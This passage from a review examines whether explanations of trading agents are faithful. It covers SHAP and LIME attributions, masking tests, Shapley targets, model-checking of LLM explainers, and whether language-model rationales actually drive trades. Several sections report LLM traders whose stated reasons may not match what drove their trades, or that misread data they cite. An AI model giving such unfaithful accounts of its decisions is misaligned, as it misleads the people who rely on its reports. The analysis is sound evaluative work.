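| Linear regression | 0.055 | −0.03 | 17.6% |
| Decision tree | 0.068 | −0.03 | 10.8% |

The last four are conventional forecasting methods whose predictions went into a standard portfolio optimiser. The index returned 31.2% a year over the period. Guan and Liu conclude that the agents traded better because they were better at predicting several steps ahead.

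These numbers offer limited support for that conclusion. The best correlation is 0.09, the only one significant at the 5% level. Each daily correlation compares just four pairs of weights, and the 20-day averages overlap, so neighbouring days are not independent evidence. The comparison covers only six models in one strongly rising market.

A bigger problem is that the benchmark doesn't test faithfulness, because it identifies the features that would have been profitable to follow, which may not be the ones the agent used. Suppose an agent traded entirely on a trend indicator during a month when only a momentum indicator was worth following. A faithful explanation would name the trend indicator and correlate poorly with the hindsight benchmark, while a false explanation that named the momentum indicator would correlate well. The correlation can provide some evidence of the agent's quality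 if the attributions are already known to be right, but it can't establish that they are right.

### SHAP and LIME on five stocks

De la Rica Escudero and colleagues explained the agent's actions instead. They trained a PPO agent on data from 2015 to 2017 and had it trade in 2017 and 2018, dividing money among Apple, Visa, Alibaba, Adobe, Sony and cash. The agent's state was the opening, high, low and closing price of each stock, 20 features in all. They built the explanation models from state-action pairs saved from training, then used SHAP, LIME and a general ranking of feature importance to explain the agent's choices during the trading period.

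Apple's closing price ranked as the most important feature overall. When importance was averaged by stock, Apple ranked first, followed by Visa, Alibaba, Adobe and Sony. LIME estimated how features contributed to individual decisions. On one day the agent put 21% of the portfolio into Apple, and the largest contributions came from Visa's high and Alibaba's close on the previous day. On another day, lower Visa prices raised Adobe's share, while Apple's high and low reduced it.

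The paper illustrates such results with an imagined investor, who notices that Alibaba's opening price increased the agent's holding of Apple. The investor is puzzled at first, then remembers that Alibaba had just reported a strong quarter, which lifted the whole technology sector. The investor concludes that the agent understands how markets are connected and trusts it more. But the agent received only 20 prices, with no news or earnings reports. It may have learned a useful link between the two stocks, or it may have picked up an accident of the training years. The attribution would be the same in both cases. The investor supplied the story about the sector and accepted it because it was plausible, without evidence that it was faithful to how the agent made its decision.

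A stock's daily open, high, low and closing prices are usually very similar, so an explanation can credit a movement in Apple to any of the four and fit almost equally well. Methods that alter each price separately can also create impossible inputs, such as a day on which Apple's high is below its low. De la Rica Escudero and colleagues found that the most important of the four prices varied by stock. They read this as a reason to keep all four, but near-duplicate features could produce the same pattern.

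The study shows that the standard tools run on a portfolio agent and produce readable output, but it includes no deletion test, intervention or other check of faithfulness. Removing Apple's prices and rerunning the policy would have been a simple way to check whether the ranking was right.

### Masking tests, narratives and twelve readers

*Enhancing Transparency and Interpretability in AI-Driven Algorithmic Trading* (Portelli, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Malta, did include a test of this kind. Its four agents traded the Dow Jones stocks and were trained with PPO, A2C, DDPG and TD3. Training again ended in June 2020, and the test year ran to June 2021. The agents performed well, with annual returns between 33% and 47%.

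Portelli explained the agents' actions with four attribution methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Three of them gave similar results for which features mattered overall, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.98. The fourth, saliency, differed; it uses only the slope at the actual input. The similarity is some evidence that the calculations are correct, but methods that share a weakness can produce the same wrong answer.

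The masking test works as follows.

1. Average the agent's orders across all 30 stocks and label the day "buy", "hold" or "sell".
2. Train a simple substitute model to predict that label from the agent's inputs.
3. Replace the features that SHAP ranks highest with zeros and measure the substitute's accuracy. Do the same for the lowest-ranked features and for random ones.

If the ranking is right, masking the top features should hurt more than masking random ones, and masking the bottom features should hurt less. The results, averaged over different numbers of masked features, were these:

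| Agent | Accuracy with nothing masked | Top features masked | Random features masked | Bottom features masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.540 | 0.429 | 0.504 | 0.541 |
| A2C | 0.444 | 0.449 | 0.455 | 0.458 |
| DDPG | 0.508 | 0.515 | 0.496 | 0.532 |
| TD3 | 0.476 | 0.518 | 0.461 | 0.513 |

Only PPO shows the expected pattern clearly. For A2C the differences are tiny. For DDPG and TD3, the substitute was more accurate with the supposedly important features masked than with random features or no features masked. Portelli describes the results for these two agents as weaker but in the expected direction, which is hard to reconcile with the figures for the top features.

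The test has another flaw, which would remain even if all four rows looked like PPO's: it masks the substitute's inputs rather than the agent's. A substitute that picks the right one of three labels about half the time is a poor stand-in, and features that matter to it may not matter to the policy. Portelli had the trained policies and could have masked their inputs directly, then measured how the orders changed.

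The single daily label also loses much of the detail in the agent's trades. An agent that sells half its stocks heavily and buys the other half just as heavily has an average order of zero, so the day counts as "hold". Portelli also fitted small decision trees to these labels to give traders readable rules. The trees matched the agents' labels on 49% to 58% of days, which is better than always guessing the most common label, but a reader who relied on the rules would be wrong about the agent's overall direction on more than two days in five.

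In the second half of the thesis, Portelli had three language models (GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4) turn these results into text for 144 trading decisions. Each prompt contained the action, the return that followed, the most influential features and some of the other results. An automatic check calculated what share of the indicators mentioned in each text were missing from the list supplied for that decision. The average ranged from 0.8% for GPT-4o writing for experts to 43.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 writing "what if" explanations for novices.

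Portelli acknowledges that this check misses wrong numbers, wrong signs and unfounded claims about causes if the text uses only permitted terms. Even a text perfectly faithful to the attributions would repeat any errors in them. Another score was higher for texts whose tone matched the direction of the later return, which can't have influenced the decision.

Twelve people with some background in finance then looked at seven charts, each followed by a matching text. They gave the explanations an average of 4.08 out of 5 for clarity and 3.75 for trust. For individual charts and texts, they gave 4.38 for clarity but only 3.13 for whether they would trust the explanation in real trading. Eleven wanted charts and text together in a trading assistant, and nobody found charts alone the most helpful for reconstructing the agent's reasoning.

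The study had twelve participants, so these results are impressions more than measurements, and they concern how plausible the explanations seemed. Participants said which format helped them follow the reasoning, but they didn't have to predict what the agent would do next. A prediction task would have shown whether the reasoning they followed matched the agent's own.

### A reason that is not among the inputs

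Even better tests would not cover everything people want to know about a policy. Suppose an agent has two days to sell 100 shares, and each order costs the square of its size because large orders push the price down. Selling everything at once costs 100², or 10,000, while selling 50 shares each day costs 50² + 50², or 5,000. The trained agent sells 50 today because selling more today would raise the total cost.

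The agent's inputs are the number of shares left and the number of days left, and it has learned to divide one by the other. Take the second day as the baseline, with 50 shares and one day left. The order is 50 on both days, so the attributions have to add up to zero. If only the number of shares changes to 100, the order becomes 100. If only the number of days changes to two, the order becomes 25. The Shapley values are

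$$\phi_{\text{shares}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(100-50)+\tfrac{1}{2}(50-25) = 37.5$$

$$\phi_{\text{days}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(25-50)+\tfrac{1}{2}(50-100) = -37.5$$

These numbers are correct. The larger holding increased the order, and the extra day reduced it by the same amount. But they leave out the squared cost, which is the reason for splitting the order, because it is not an input. It affected the agent's weights through the rewards during training.

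A programmer could write a rule that sells equal amounts on each remaining day because a client asked for it. The rule would produce the same orders as the agent from the same inputs, so any method that only runs the policy on altered inputs would explain both in the same way. Testing whether the agent splits its sales because of trading costs requires changing those costs and retraining it. With a flat fee of 1,000 per order, two sales would cost twice as much as one, so a well-trained agent should stop splitting. If it kept splitting, something else in the training set-up would be responsible.

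For a trained agent in use, a supplement that takes less work is to compare the chosen action with an alternative in the simulator. A result such as "Selling everything today would have cost 10,000 instead of 5,000" gives a risk manager the missing information. It shows that splitting the sale was better under the assumed costs. It doesn't prove that the agent learned to split for that reason, and in a real market the future cost is itself an estimate.

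### Actions, value estimates and performance

An explanation of even a single policy can therefore address several quantities. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) distinguish three of them and argue that earlier work often explained one while appearing to explain another.

The most direct target is the action. For a set $C$ of known features, they define the output of the Shapley calculation as

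$$v(C) = \sum_{s'} p^{\pi}(s' \mid s_C)\;\pi(a \mid s')$$

This is the average probability of action $a$ over all states that share the known features, weighted by how often the agent visits them. The resulting attributions describe which features influenced the decision. When actions are numbers, such as order sizes, the action's value can replace the probability.

The weighting changes the result in the share sale, where the agent visits only two states, 100 shares with two days left and 50 shares with one day left. It sells 50 in both, so $v(C)$ is always 50 and both attributions are zero. The earlier figures of 37.5 and −37.5 came from states that never occur under this policy, such as 100 shares with one day left. Both answers are defensible. The earlier figures describe how the rule would respond to unusual inputs, while the zeros show that neither feature distinguishes the agent's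 decisions in practice. Beechey and colleagues point out that the standard SHAP software ignores correlations between features, so users get the first kind of answer without choosing it.

Replacing $\pi(a \mid s')$ with $V(s')$ in the formula gives attributions for the value estimate, which is a separate target. Beechey and colleagues use a small grid to show that these attributions may not explain the agent's action. Each move subtracts 1 from the total reward, and reaching the exit adds 10. The agent can collect 8 in total from the lower row and 9 from the upper row, and the best move is north from every square. For an agent in the lower row, the row coordinate gets an attribution of −0.5 because knowing it lowers the predicted total from an average of 8.5 to 8, but the agent would go north whether or not it knew the row.

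Attributing the value estimate to its inputs can also lead to the opposite mistake, which is to miss inputs that determine the action. A perfect player of noughts and crosses always draws against a perfect opponent, so the value estimate is the same in every position. Every square therefore gets an attribution of zero, including the two squares whose marks force the player to block.

Guan and Liu's weights are of this type because they explain the expected reward of a fixed portfolio. Beechey and colleagues conclude that such attributions explain the value function as a predictor and have no meaningful relation to the agent's behaviour or performance.

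Performance, the third target, is the return the agent actually achieves when it must act with or without a feature. Their example is a driver at a junction where both roads are equally short, who turns left on seeing a road sign and right otherwise. The sign fully explains the turn, but the driver would arrive just as soon without it. A trading policy might likewise use the day of the week to choose between two equally good shares. The day of the week would then get a large attribution for the action and none for performance.

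A fund needs to decide whether it wants to explain the agent's actions, its performance, or its value estimates. A compliance officer who wants to know why an order went out needs attributions for the action. A manager deciding whether to keep paying for a data feed needs attributions for performance, because a feed can change many trades without improving the results. Attributions for the value estimate would not answer either question.

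*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) keeps the three-way division under the names behaviour, outcomes and prediction. It also criticises an alternative that trains the agent with some features hidden. To keep training stable, that method hides only a few features at a time, whereas a Shapley value requires every possible subset. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a model on noisy samples to predict the attributions across many states, which is faster than calculating them exactly. This makes the framework more practical but adds prediction errors. Performance is especially hard to explain in finance, because measuring a feature's contribution means letting the agent trade without it, and a replay of past prices leaves out the agent's own effect on them.

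### Checking language models against exact answers

Portelli's language models worked from attributions. Another approach is to describe the situation to a language model and ask it why an agent acted as it did. In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (August 2026), Gross and Spieker tested whether language models have enough knowledge of a decision problem to give such explanations.

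They used model checking, in which a program works through every state of a small, fully specified problem and calculates exact probabilities. For a trading problem it can calculate the highest possible chance of reaching a target portfolio value from a given state. A language model's answer is then simply right or wrong, with no need for human raters. There were ten types of question:

- For a single state, how likely is success, and does every successful route pass through this state (a "bottleneck")?
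- Which action is best, which is worst, and how do all the actions rank?
- Does a group of states contain a bottleneck, or a dead end from which success is impossible?
- Of two states, which is more promising, which is safer, and which is the bottleneck?

The seven test problems included a simplified stock market, in which the agent had to reach a target value without going bankrupt. The others were puzzles and control tasks, such as crossing a river and managing a dam. For each question type, Gross and Spieker asked about at most 20 cases and favoured those they expected to be difficult.

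| Answers from | Average score, all problems | Score, stock market |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Random guessing | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.43 | 0.34 |

The best model failed about 15% of the tests, the middle one 30% and the smallest 57%. When the cases were random instead of difficult, the smallest model did about as well as guessing. Questions about dead ends and worst actions were among the hardest. These questions matter in trading, where explaining a decision often requires stating what the agent was trying to avoid.

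Some individual stock-market results show the risk of relying on one type of question. Gemma 3 1B named the best action correctly in every case but scored zero on naming the worst action and on ranking the actions. It may have been giving a default answer that happened to be right. Qwen3.5 answered all the best-action, worst-action and ranking questions correctly but scored only 0.53 on estimating the probability of success in the difficult cases.

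Gross and Spieker regard passing these tests as necessary for faithfulness, because a language model that is wrong about the environment cannot faithfully explain a policy acting in it. This holds for explanations that make claims about the environment, such as "it sold because holding risked bankruptcy", but is less convincing for narrower ones. A language model could correctly report that a policy sold because the price fell below a threshold, even if it cannot determine whether selling was wise.

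Passing the tests is also far from sufficient, because the questions concern the best possible behaviour, while a trained policy may be mediocre or may reach a good action for a bad reason. In the share sale, model checking could confirm that splitting the order saves 5,000, but not that the agent learned to split it because of the saving. Gross and Spieker note that the same method could check facts about a particular policy, which would catch false statements about where its decisions lead.

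The scores depend on hand-written descriptions of each problem, and different wording could change them. Each model answered each question only once. All three models were open-weight, and stronger commercial ones may do better. Gross and Spieker suggest that the results indicate how far to trust the same models where no exact answers exist. Applying the results to a real market is a long extrapolation, because nobody can list a market's states or the true probabilities of moving between them.

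## Whether a language model's output reaches the trade

In many stacked systems, a language model's output goes through a policy, an optimiser or a set of limits before the system places an order. The model's text can therefore describe the market well and still have little to do with the order. Three studies show different ways this can happen, although none directly measured how much the orders depended on the language model.

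### A monthly strategy reduced to one number

In Darmanin and Vella's system, GPT-4o mini writes a new strategy for a stock every 20 trading days. With one prompt, the model picks the month's three most important news items and scores them. With a second prompt, it combines these scores with prices, company accounts, economic data and option prices. It then returns a direction (long or short), a confidence from 1 to 3, the five most important features and a rationale of up to 350 words. The news contains no company names or dates, so that the model can't recall how the share price moved next.

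The trading agent receives only the signal

$$\tau = d \cdot \frac{c}{3} \cdot \big[0.01 + 0.99\,(1-H)\big]$$

where $d$ is +1 for long and −1 for short, $c$ is the confidence, and $H$ is the entropy, a measure from 0 to 1 of how undecided the model was between possible next words. A short recommendation with a confidence of 3 and an entropy of 0.15 becomes −0.85. Two strategies with contradictory rationales are identical to the agent if these three values match. The signal also stays the same for 20 days while the agent trades daily. If the agent changes position in the middle of the month, the immediate cause must be another input, such as a price.

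The ten reviewers' ratings measure how plausible the rationales are. They averaged 2.70 out of 3 for economic soundness, 2.65 for fidelity to professional practice and 2.80 for attention to risk. One reviewer objected that a momentum indicator near 40 hardly counts as "oversold"; the prompt sets the threshold at 30.

Darmanin and Vella measured the effect of guidance on two trading results, the Sharpe ratio and maximum drawdown. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. Multiplying a daily ratio by √252 gives an annual one, so an average of 0.05% a day above the risk-free rate with a standard deviation of 1% gives about 0.79. Maximum drawdown is the largest fall from a peak as a share of that peak. A portfolio that falls from a peak of $120 to $90 has a drawdown of 25%.

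| | Agent without guidance | Agent with guidance | Language model's strategy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpe ratio, mean of six stocks | 0.64 | 1.10 | 1.03 |
| Maximum drawdown, mean of six stocks | 36% | 31% | 35% |
| Sharpe ratio, Apple | 1.42 | 1.70 | 2.09 |
| Maximum drawdown, Apple | 45% | 29% | 28% |

The gain in the Sharpe ratio is large, but drawdown improved on only three of the six stocks. The Sharpe ratios in the first column match those in the earlier paper that introduced the unguided agent, but when Darmanin and Vella reran that agent, they sometimes got very different results, such as −0.54 instead of 0.23 for Google and 0.63 instead of 0.15 for Meta. With the rerun figures, the guided agent would still be well ahead on average but behind on Meta.

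It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the content of the advice. An extra input changes how a network trains, and no control agent received shuffled signals.

In December 2018, the study's language model recommended shorting Apple with a signal strength above 0.8, but the guided agent held a long position throughout the decline. The agent estimates the future reward of each action and chooses the action with the highest estimate, and its estimates were consistently lower for going short than for going long. Darmanin and Vella say this was because the stocks had mostly risen in the past and because a constraint meant to limit borrowing forced the agent to buy back shares after price rises, which made short positions less rewarding. The constraint therefore affected the trade through what the agent had learned, as well as through any order it blocked on the day. The December strategy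 presumably gave reasons for selling, which would not explain why the agent stayed long. The signal may still have narrowed the gap between the two estimates without reversing it.

### Features that predict returns but may hurt trading

Yang passes more of the language model's output to the trading policy. A frozen Qwen3 model reads each day's news and filings on a stock and returns four numbers, for sentiment, importance, novelty and conflict between reports. A PPO policy trained on data from 2023 and 2024 uses these numbers and prices to trade 20 large US stocks and an index fund.

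Yang chose the prompt by its information coefficient, which is the correlation between each day's ranking of the stocks by a feature and their ranking by return over the next five days. A value of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. Claude, another language model, suggested changes to the prompt, and Yang tested them on news from January 2025. The chosen prompt included worked examples of how to score a news item.

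The paper's abstract gives a coefficient above 0.15 on held-out data, but the average coefficients in its tables are only 0.011 to 0.040. The figures above 0.15, which are 0.177 for importance and 0.233 for conflict, are a different measure: the average coefficient divided by its day-to-day standard deviation. Multiplying 0.233 by the square root of 117 days gives 2.52, the t-statistic in the same row, which confirms this. Both figures also come from 2023 and 2024, the policy's training period. The prompt chosen using January 2025 data scored 0.104 on this second measure that month and −0.044 in February. The features were at best weakly related to returns, and the relation may not have lasted.

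Even a perfect coefficient would not guarantee a profit. Suppose three stocks have news scores of 0.6, 0.2 and −0.3, and then return −4%, −6% and −9%. The two rankings match, so the coefficient is 1, but a policy that buys the stock with the best news loses 4%. The coefficient measures only how well the scores rank the stocks by return, and a policy must also set how much to hold when the whole market is falling.

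According to Yang, the results were poor in early 2025 because market-wide risk mattered more than news about individual companies during the tariff shock, and because the policy had learned to use the news features in calmer years. A policy with market-wide features, such as expected volatility and interest rates, had a Sharpe ratio of −0.01 in that half-year, about the same as a policy with prices alone. Adding the news features lowered it to −0.27, still better than the −0.41 with news features alone.

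This is a reasonable account, but the evidence for it is weak because results varied so much between training runs. One run of the price-only policy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.16 in that half-year, while the average over five runs was 0.01. The comparison also doesn't isolate the language model, because two inputs that came from it, a market sentiment score and a flag for major economic events, were in both the "news" and the "market-wide" sets.

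Yang also writes that the agent gives 58% of its decision weight to market-wide inputs. That figure comes from a separate decision-tree model trained to predict five-day returns, and the agent's policy may weigh the same inputs quite differently. Portelli's masking test had a similar problem, because Portelli drew conclusions about the agent from a test of a substitute.

### When limits and optimisers set the portfolio

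The *CLQT* benchmark (Qu and Chen, 2026) runs language models as portfolio managers and records each stage of the decision. A conventional optimiser first proposes portfolio weights. The language model then suggests adjustments, and the system changes the result only as much as needed to meet its limits on holdings and turnover. In one of the two operating modes, another call to the language model acts as a risk officer that can reject the plan. The benchmark stores the adjustments before and after the limits apply. Like the cap on the carmaker holding, these limits can turn different proposals into the same portfolio.

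Qu and Chen removed parts of the system one at a time and in groups to find out which ones mattered. They had a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rebalance a portfolio of large US stocks every two weeks from June 2025 to June 2026. The most reduced version had no news, economic data, memory, optimiser or review of past decisions. Its analysis was half as long as the full version's and used half as many signals, and it considered no new stocks.

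| | Full version | Reduced version | Index fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpe ratio | 2.26 | 2.52 | 2.29 |
| Volatility | 11.0% | 10.9% | 11.9% |
| Maximum drawdown | 4.1% | 4.2% | 8.9% |

The 0.26 gap in the Sharpe ratio is well within the typical variation of ±0.42 between repeated runs of the full version. In one round in November 2025, the full version weighed about 128 signals and produced a detailed allocation with a list of exclusions. The reduced version's entire rationale was a one-line note accepting, without adjustments, a default portfolio that spreads risk evenly across holdings.

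Qu and Chen conclude that the limits contained the reduced version's worse decisions. That version proposed the largest trades, yet its final portfolio was no more concentrated than the others. They infer this by elimination, since they never tested a version with only the limits removed. The index fund also rose 27% over the year, and almost any diversified portfolio of large US stocks would have done well. Portfolios with different holdings can have similar returns, so the result doesn't show how much the language model affected individual trades.

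The one-line note may even be the more faithful rationale. If the default rule set the portfolio, a note to that effect would give the actual cause, while a page of market analysis would not. Yet an expert rating the two texts would almost certainly prefer the analysis.

Elsewhere in the benchmark, a separate language model judged whether each portfolio followed from the preceding analysis. In the year-long test, the average score was 2.12 out of 5. In one case, the analysis called for less Tesla and the portfolio held more. In another, every holding was between 7.1% and 7.3%, even though the combined signal was strongly positive for one company and strongly negative for another. The judge scored portfolios after the optimiser and the limits had changed them, so a low score doesn't show that the language model contradicted itself. An optimiser that flattened the model's suggestions would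 produce the same mismatch.

Software failures can also keep an analysis from reaching the market. During four weeks of paper trading in mid-2026, Gemini 3.5 Flash made no trades in 9 of 18 rounds when it ran without the staged committee process. In one of these rounds, it had worked out a full case for ten rising stocks but used up its allowance of tool calls before submitting an allocation, so the system kept the old portfolio by default. MiniMax-M3 made no trades in 8 rounds because its output was in the wrong format. After Qu and Chen changed how the system handled such errors, both models traded in every round of the remaining six days. Someone who read only the trading record could have mistaken those 17 rounds for deliberate caution.

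### The swap test

A more direct test of whether the language model's output reaches the trade is to replace that output with another day's and rerun the later steps. The test works as follows for the invented carmaker trade.

1. Save everything that went into the order, including the news score, the prices, the volatility and the 600 shares already in the fund.
2. Replace the news score of 0.6 with the carmaker's score from another day, and leave the rest unchanged.
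3. Run the forecaster, the policy and the risk limit again, with the same random draws if the policy uses any.
4. Record the policy's order and the executed order, then repeat with scores from other days.

Suppose four other days give these results:

| News score | Policy's order | Executed order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (actual) | 1,000 | 400 |
| 0.3 | 950 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 920 | 400 |
| 0 | 900 | 400 |
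| −0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The policy's order changes by about 308 shares on average, and the executed order by 100. The individual rows are more informative than these averages because they show that any of the three milder scores would have led to the same purchase, while bad news would have cancelled it. An accurate explanation is therefore that the fund bought 400 shares because the news wasn't bad and the cap allowed no more. It would be misleading to say that the fund bought because the news was very good, since neutral news would have had the same result.

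Rerunning the forecaster measures the total effect of the news score, including its effect through the forecast. Keeping the forecast at 0.8% would isolate the score's direct effect on the policy. Both methods are legitimate, but a report has to specify which one it used.

Using real scores from another day has an advantage over using zeros, because a sentiment of zero has its own meaning and several zeros together may never occur in real data. In Yang's system, the tester would swap the sentiment, importance, conflict and novelty scores as a set, so that all four still come from the same day. The set can still clash with prices on the day being tested, but choosing a replacement day with similar volatility makes that less likely.

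A performance comparison such as Yang's uses separately trained policies, so a gap in returns might come from the features or from luck in training. Equal returns don't show that the features had no effect, because a policy could make hundreds of different trades in response to the news and still earn the same amount. The swap test uses one trained policy and examines one order, so it can show whether the language model's output changed that order, but not whether the change was profitable.

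In Darmanin and Vella's system, someone could test whether the language model's advice affected a trade by replacing the December signal of about −0.8 with +0.8. If the agent held the same long position either way, the advice didn't determine that trade. If the position changed, the direction of the advice mattered, but the test doesn't check the rationale, so the 350 words of reasons might still be a poor account of why the language model chose that direction.

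None of the three studies included a swap test. Darmanin and Vella compared agents trained with and without the signal, and Yang did the same with sets of features. Qu and Chen removed modules, but a language model still made the decisions in every version. Their benchmark would make a swap fairly easy, because it already stores the model's proposed adjustments. It also includes a probe that measures the difference in portfolio weights between paired decisions. They built the probe to detect leaks of future information and did not use it in this campaign.

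### Tests on other parts of the chain

The published experiment most similar to the swap test changes what the language model reads. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) altered the inputs to five GPT-4o-based trading agents at 30 important moments for each of ten US stocks. They removed or changed major events, replaced price histories with averages or random walks, and altered technical and accounting figures. Between 69% and 82% of the agents' predictions stayed the same.

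Li and colleagues attribute this to memory. The test covered January 2022 to June 2023, before GPT-4o's training cutoff, and the model correctly answered over 85% of questions about market events in that period. If so, a rationale that cited the day's earnings report would be false, because the model would have made the same prediction without it. However, some stability is expected, because a sensible agent with only a few possible predictions will often give the same one after a minor change. The reported averages don't separate the types of change.

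The model's memory of its training data may also have affected Yang's features. Qu and Chen give June 2025 as the knowledge cutoff for the same version of Qwen3, so the model could have read about the price moves of 2023 and 2024 that its features appeared to predict. Darmanin and Vella reduced this risk by hiding names and dates.

*A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) intervenes inside the language model, strengthening or weakening internal features that make its reading of news more positive or negative. A simple rule then buys every stock with a positive label and shorts every stock with a negative one. The portfolio's Sharpe ratio changed smoothly as the strength of the intervention varied. There is no policy or optimiser between the labels and the trades, so any changed label automatically changes the portfolio. The result is good evidence that the internal features affect the labels,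 but it doesn't show that the labels would affect trades in a system where a policy can override them.

The text and numbers in a single answer can also disagree. In *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline*, Soleimani (2025) had two language models write recession scenarios for seven large economies and calculated the resulting portfolio losses. Each scenario gives levels for growth, inflation and interest rates, the implied changes from an official forecast, and a written rationale. The loss calculation works out the changes from the levels and ignores the changes stated in the scenario. If the forecast is for growth of 1.5% and a scenario gives a level of −1% but describes a fall of 4 points, the calculation uses a fall of 2.5 points.

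This kind of contradiction occurred in 90% of scenarios from the smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5.6-luna's arithmetic was consistent, but the severity of its scenarios depended heavily on ranges suggested in the prompt. When Soleimani removed those ranges, the recessions in the model's scenarios became 1.6 percentage points milder. An explanation that attributed the size of the loss to the model's economic forecast would omit the effect of the ranges chosen by the person who wrote the prompt.

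## The reasons language-model trading agents give for their trades

In some systems, the language model chooses the trade itself and gives its reasons, usually in the same answer. Those reasons are more likely to have shaped the trade than if a later component could override the model. But the model can still write a sound analysis of the news and choose its trade because of something it doesn't mention. Several recent studies compare agents' stated reasons with other records, such as the data an agent requested, the returns it earned and the trades in its account.

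### An agent that requests its own data

*AlphaQuanter* (Deng, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a single language model to gather data and trade, so the model is itself the policy. The model handles one stock on one day as follows.

1. The model receives the stock's symbol and the date, and writes a short plan.
2. It writes what it wants to know next and requests it from a tool. The tools supply prices and technical indicators, company accounts, news and social-media sentiment, and economic data.
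3. It reads the result and writes down what it concludes.
4. It either requests more data or finishes with "buy", "sell" or "hold".

The main part of the training reward compares the final answer with a weighted average of the stock's returns over the following days.

| Average return that followed | Buy | Sell | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1.5% | +1 | −1 | −0.75 |
| Between −1.5% and 1.5% | −0.5 | −0.5 | +1 |
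| Below −1.5% | −1 | +1 | −0.75 |

The rest of the reward penalises reasoning text outside a target length, too few or too many tool calls, and calls in the wrong format. It also discourages the agent from collecting all its data in one round and answering immediately. No part of the reward depends on whether the reasons are true, so an agent that made the right trade would lose no reward for giving false reasons of the right length.

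Deng and colleagues tested the agent on five large technology stocks in the first half of 2025. The larger version, with 7 billion parameters, had an average annualised return of 34.9%, compared with 12.9% for holding the stocks. The Sharpe ratios were closer, at 0.65 and 0.57. The same model without the training returned 4.5%.

### What the raters scored

For their faithfulness analysis, Deng and colleagues drew 50 inputs at random and collected the outputs of three systems for each. Three PhD-level raters scored every output from 0 to 2 on three scales:

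- Alignment is high if the tool calls match the information that the text says the agent needs.
- Evidence grounding is high if the tool results support the one or two claims most central to the decision.
- Conciseness is high if the output has few redundant tool calls and little padding.

The raters' agreement was 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

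| System | Alignment | Grounding | Conciseness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several agents that debate | 1.20 | 1.24 | 1.03 | 1.16 |
| One agent, prompts only | 1.38 | 1.18 | 1.32 | 1.29 |
| One agent, trained (AlphaQuanter) | 1.70 | 1.28 | 1.68 | 1.56 |

Nearly all of AlphaQuanter's lead comes from alignment and conciseness. The reward penalised long texts and surplus tool calls, so training fairly directly rewarded conciseness. Grounding comes closest to measuring whether the reasons are true, and the three systems are only 0.10 apart on that scale, which could be noise with 50 inputs. An average grounding score of 1.28 out of 2 suggests that roughly a third of the claims raters checked had no support in the tool results.

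The paper's worked example, a decision on Microsoft shares on 16 May 2025, shows how an output can do well on one scale and badly on another. The agent announces each step and then requests the matching data, so its alignment is good. It requests, among other data, the relative strength index, a momentum indicator. Values above 70 suggest that a price has risen too fast. The agent writes that the index has been "trending slightly lower", which could mean growing pressure to sell, but the values it had just received rose from about 72 to 77.

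Grounding also differs from faithfulness. If the misread index pushed the agent towards selling, its rationale was faithful to the decision even though it misdescribed the market. A rationale can also be grounded but unfaithful, as when an agent accurately cites a real news item but would have made the same trade without it. The raters compared the text with the tool calls and their results. That comparison can't establish that the stated reason caused the trade, because nobody changed the reason or the data to see whether the trade would change.

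The tool log can at least rule out some causes. If an agent never requested a company's accounts, they can't have influenced it through that tool, and any figures it cites from them must have come from somewhere else. In an example from Deng and colleagues, the model, before training, writes that it will fetch Google's prices, requests the prices and two indicators it hadn't mentioned, and answers "sell" in the same message. They present this as a mismatch between the text and the tool calls, but the timing is a more serious problem because the model answered before it could receive any of the data.

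### Which inputs the reasons mention

*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) ran 21 language models on live data for 50 trading days, from August to October 2025. Each model divided one portfolio among 15 US stocks and cash, and another among ten Polymarket questions. It received its current holdings, recent prices and news, and wrote its reasoning before choosing the portfolio weights. A separate language model then labelled which of these three inputs each day's reasoning mentioned. News came up most often, followed by price history and then holdings.

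These labels show what the agents wrote about, which may differ from what they based their trades on. In late August, the models' average cash share fell from 17% to 7.5% within four trading days while large technology stocks were rising. GPT-4.1 attributed its purchases to strong earnings momentum and positive analyst sentiment. Rising prices alone might have led it to buy the same stocks, and the label "mentions news" would be correct either way.

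Yu and colleagues also tested whether the agents were guessing at random. They replaced each day's portfolio with one the agent had chosen 1 to 16 days earlier. If an agent makes good use of current information, its old portfolios should do worse. On Polymarket, the delay lowered returns by about 2%. In stocks, a two-day delay raised returns by 0.03%. Yu and colleagues conclude that the agents' strategies depend on current market signals. The Polymarket result supports this conclusion, but the stock result barely supports it.

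The way they calculate the effect makes the stock result even harder to interpret. According to their formula, a longer delay also shortens the measurement period, so a 16-day delay leaves only 18 of the 50 days. All 21 models made money in stocks, so a shorter period would reduce their total return even if old decisions were just as good as new ones. On Polymarket, 17 of the 21 lost money, so a shorter period would tend to help the delayed portfolios, which makes the loss from delay there more convincing.

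Even a clear effect would not show which input caused it, because a delayed portfolio is based on old news, old prices and old holdings. A swap test that gave the agent last week's news with today's prices would isolate the effect of the news.

*TRUSTTRADE* (Li, Gonsalves and colleagues, 2026) compared how decisions developed within a single run for nine language-model traders and for 19 students and faculty members at Harvard. The people saw one kind of information at a time, such as company accounts or news, and chose a provisional action at each stage. Their early choices mostly matched their final ones, whereas the language models' intermediate decisions often differed from the final action until the last stage. An explanation built from the intermediate analyses could therefore give reasons for a trade that the system later rejected. The people's consistency does not prove that the early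 information decided their trades, since people may be reluctant to change a choice they have already stated.

### Better-rated reasons, similar returns

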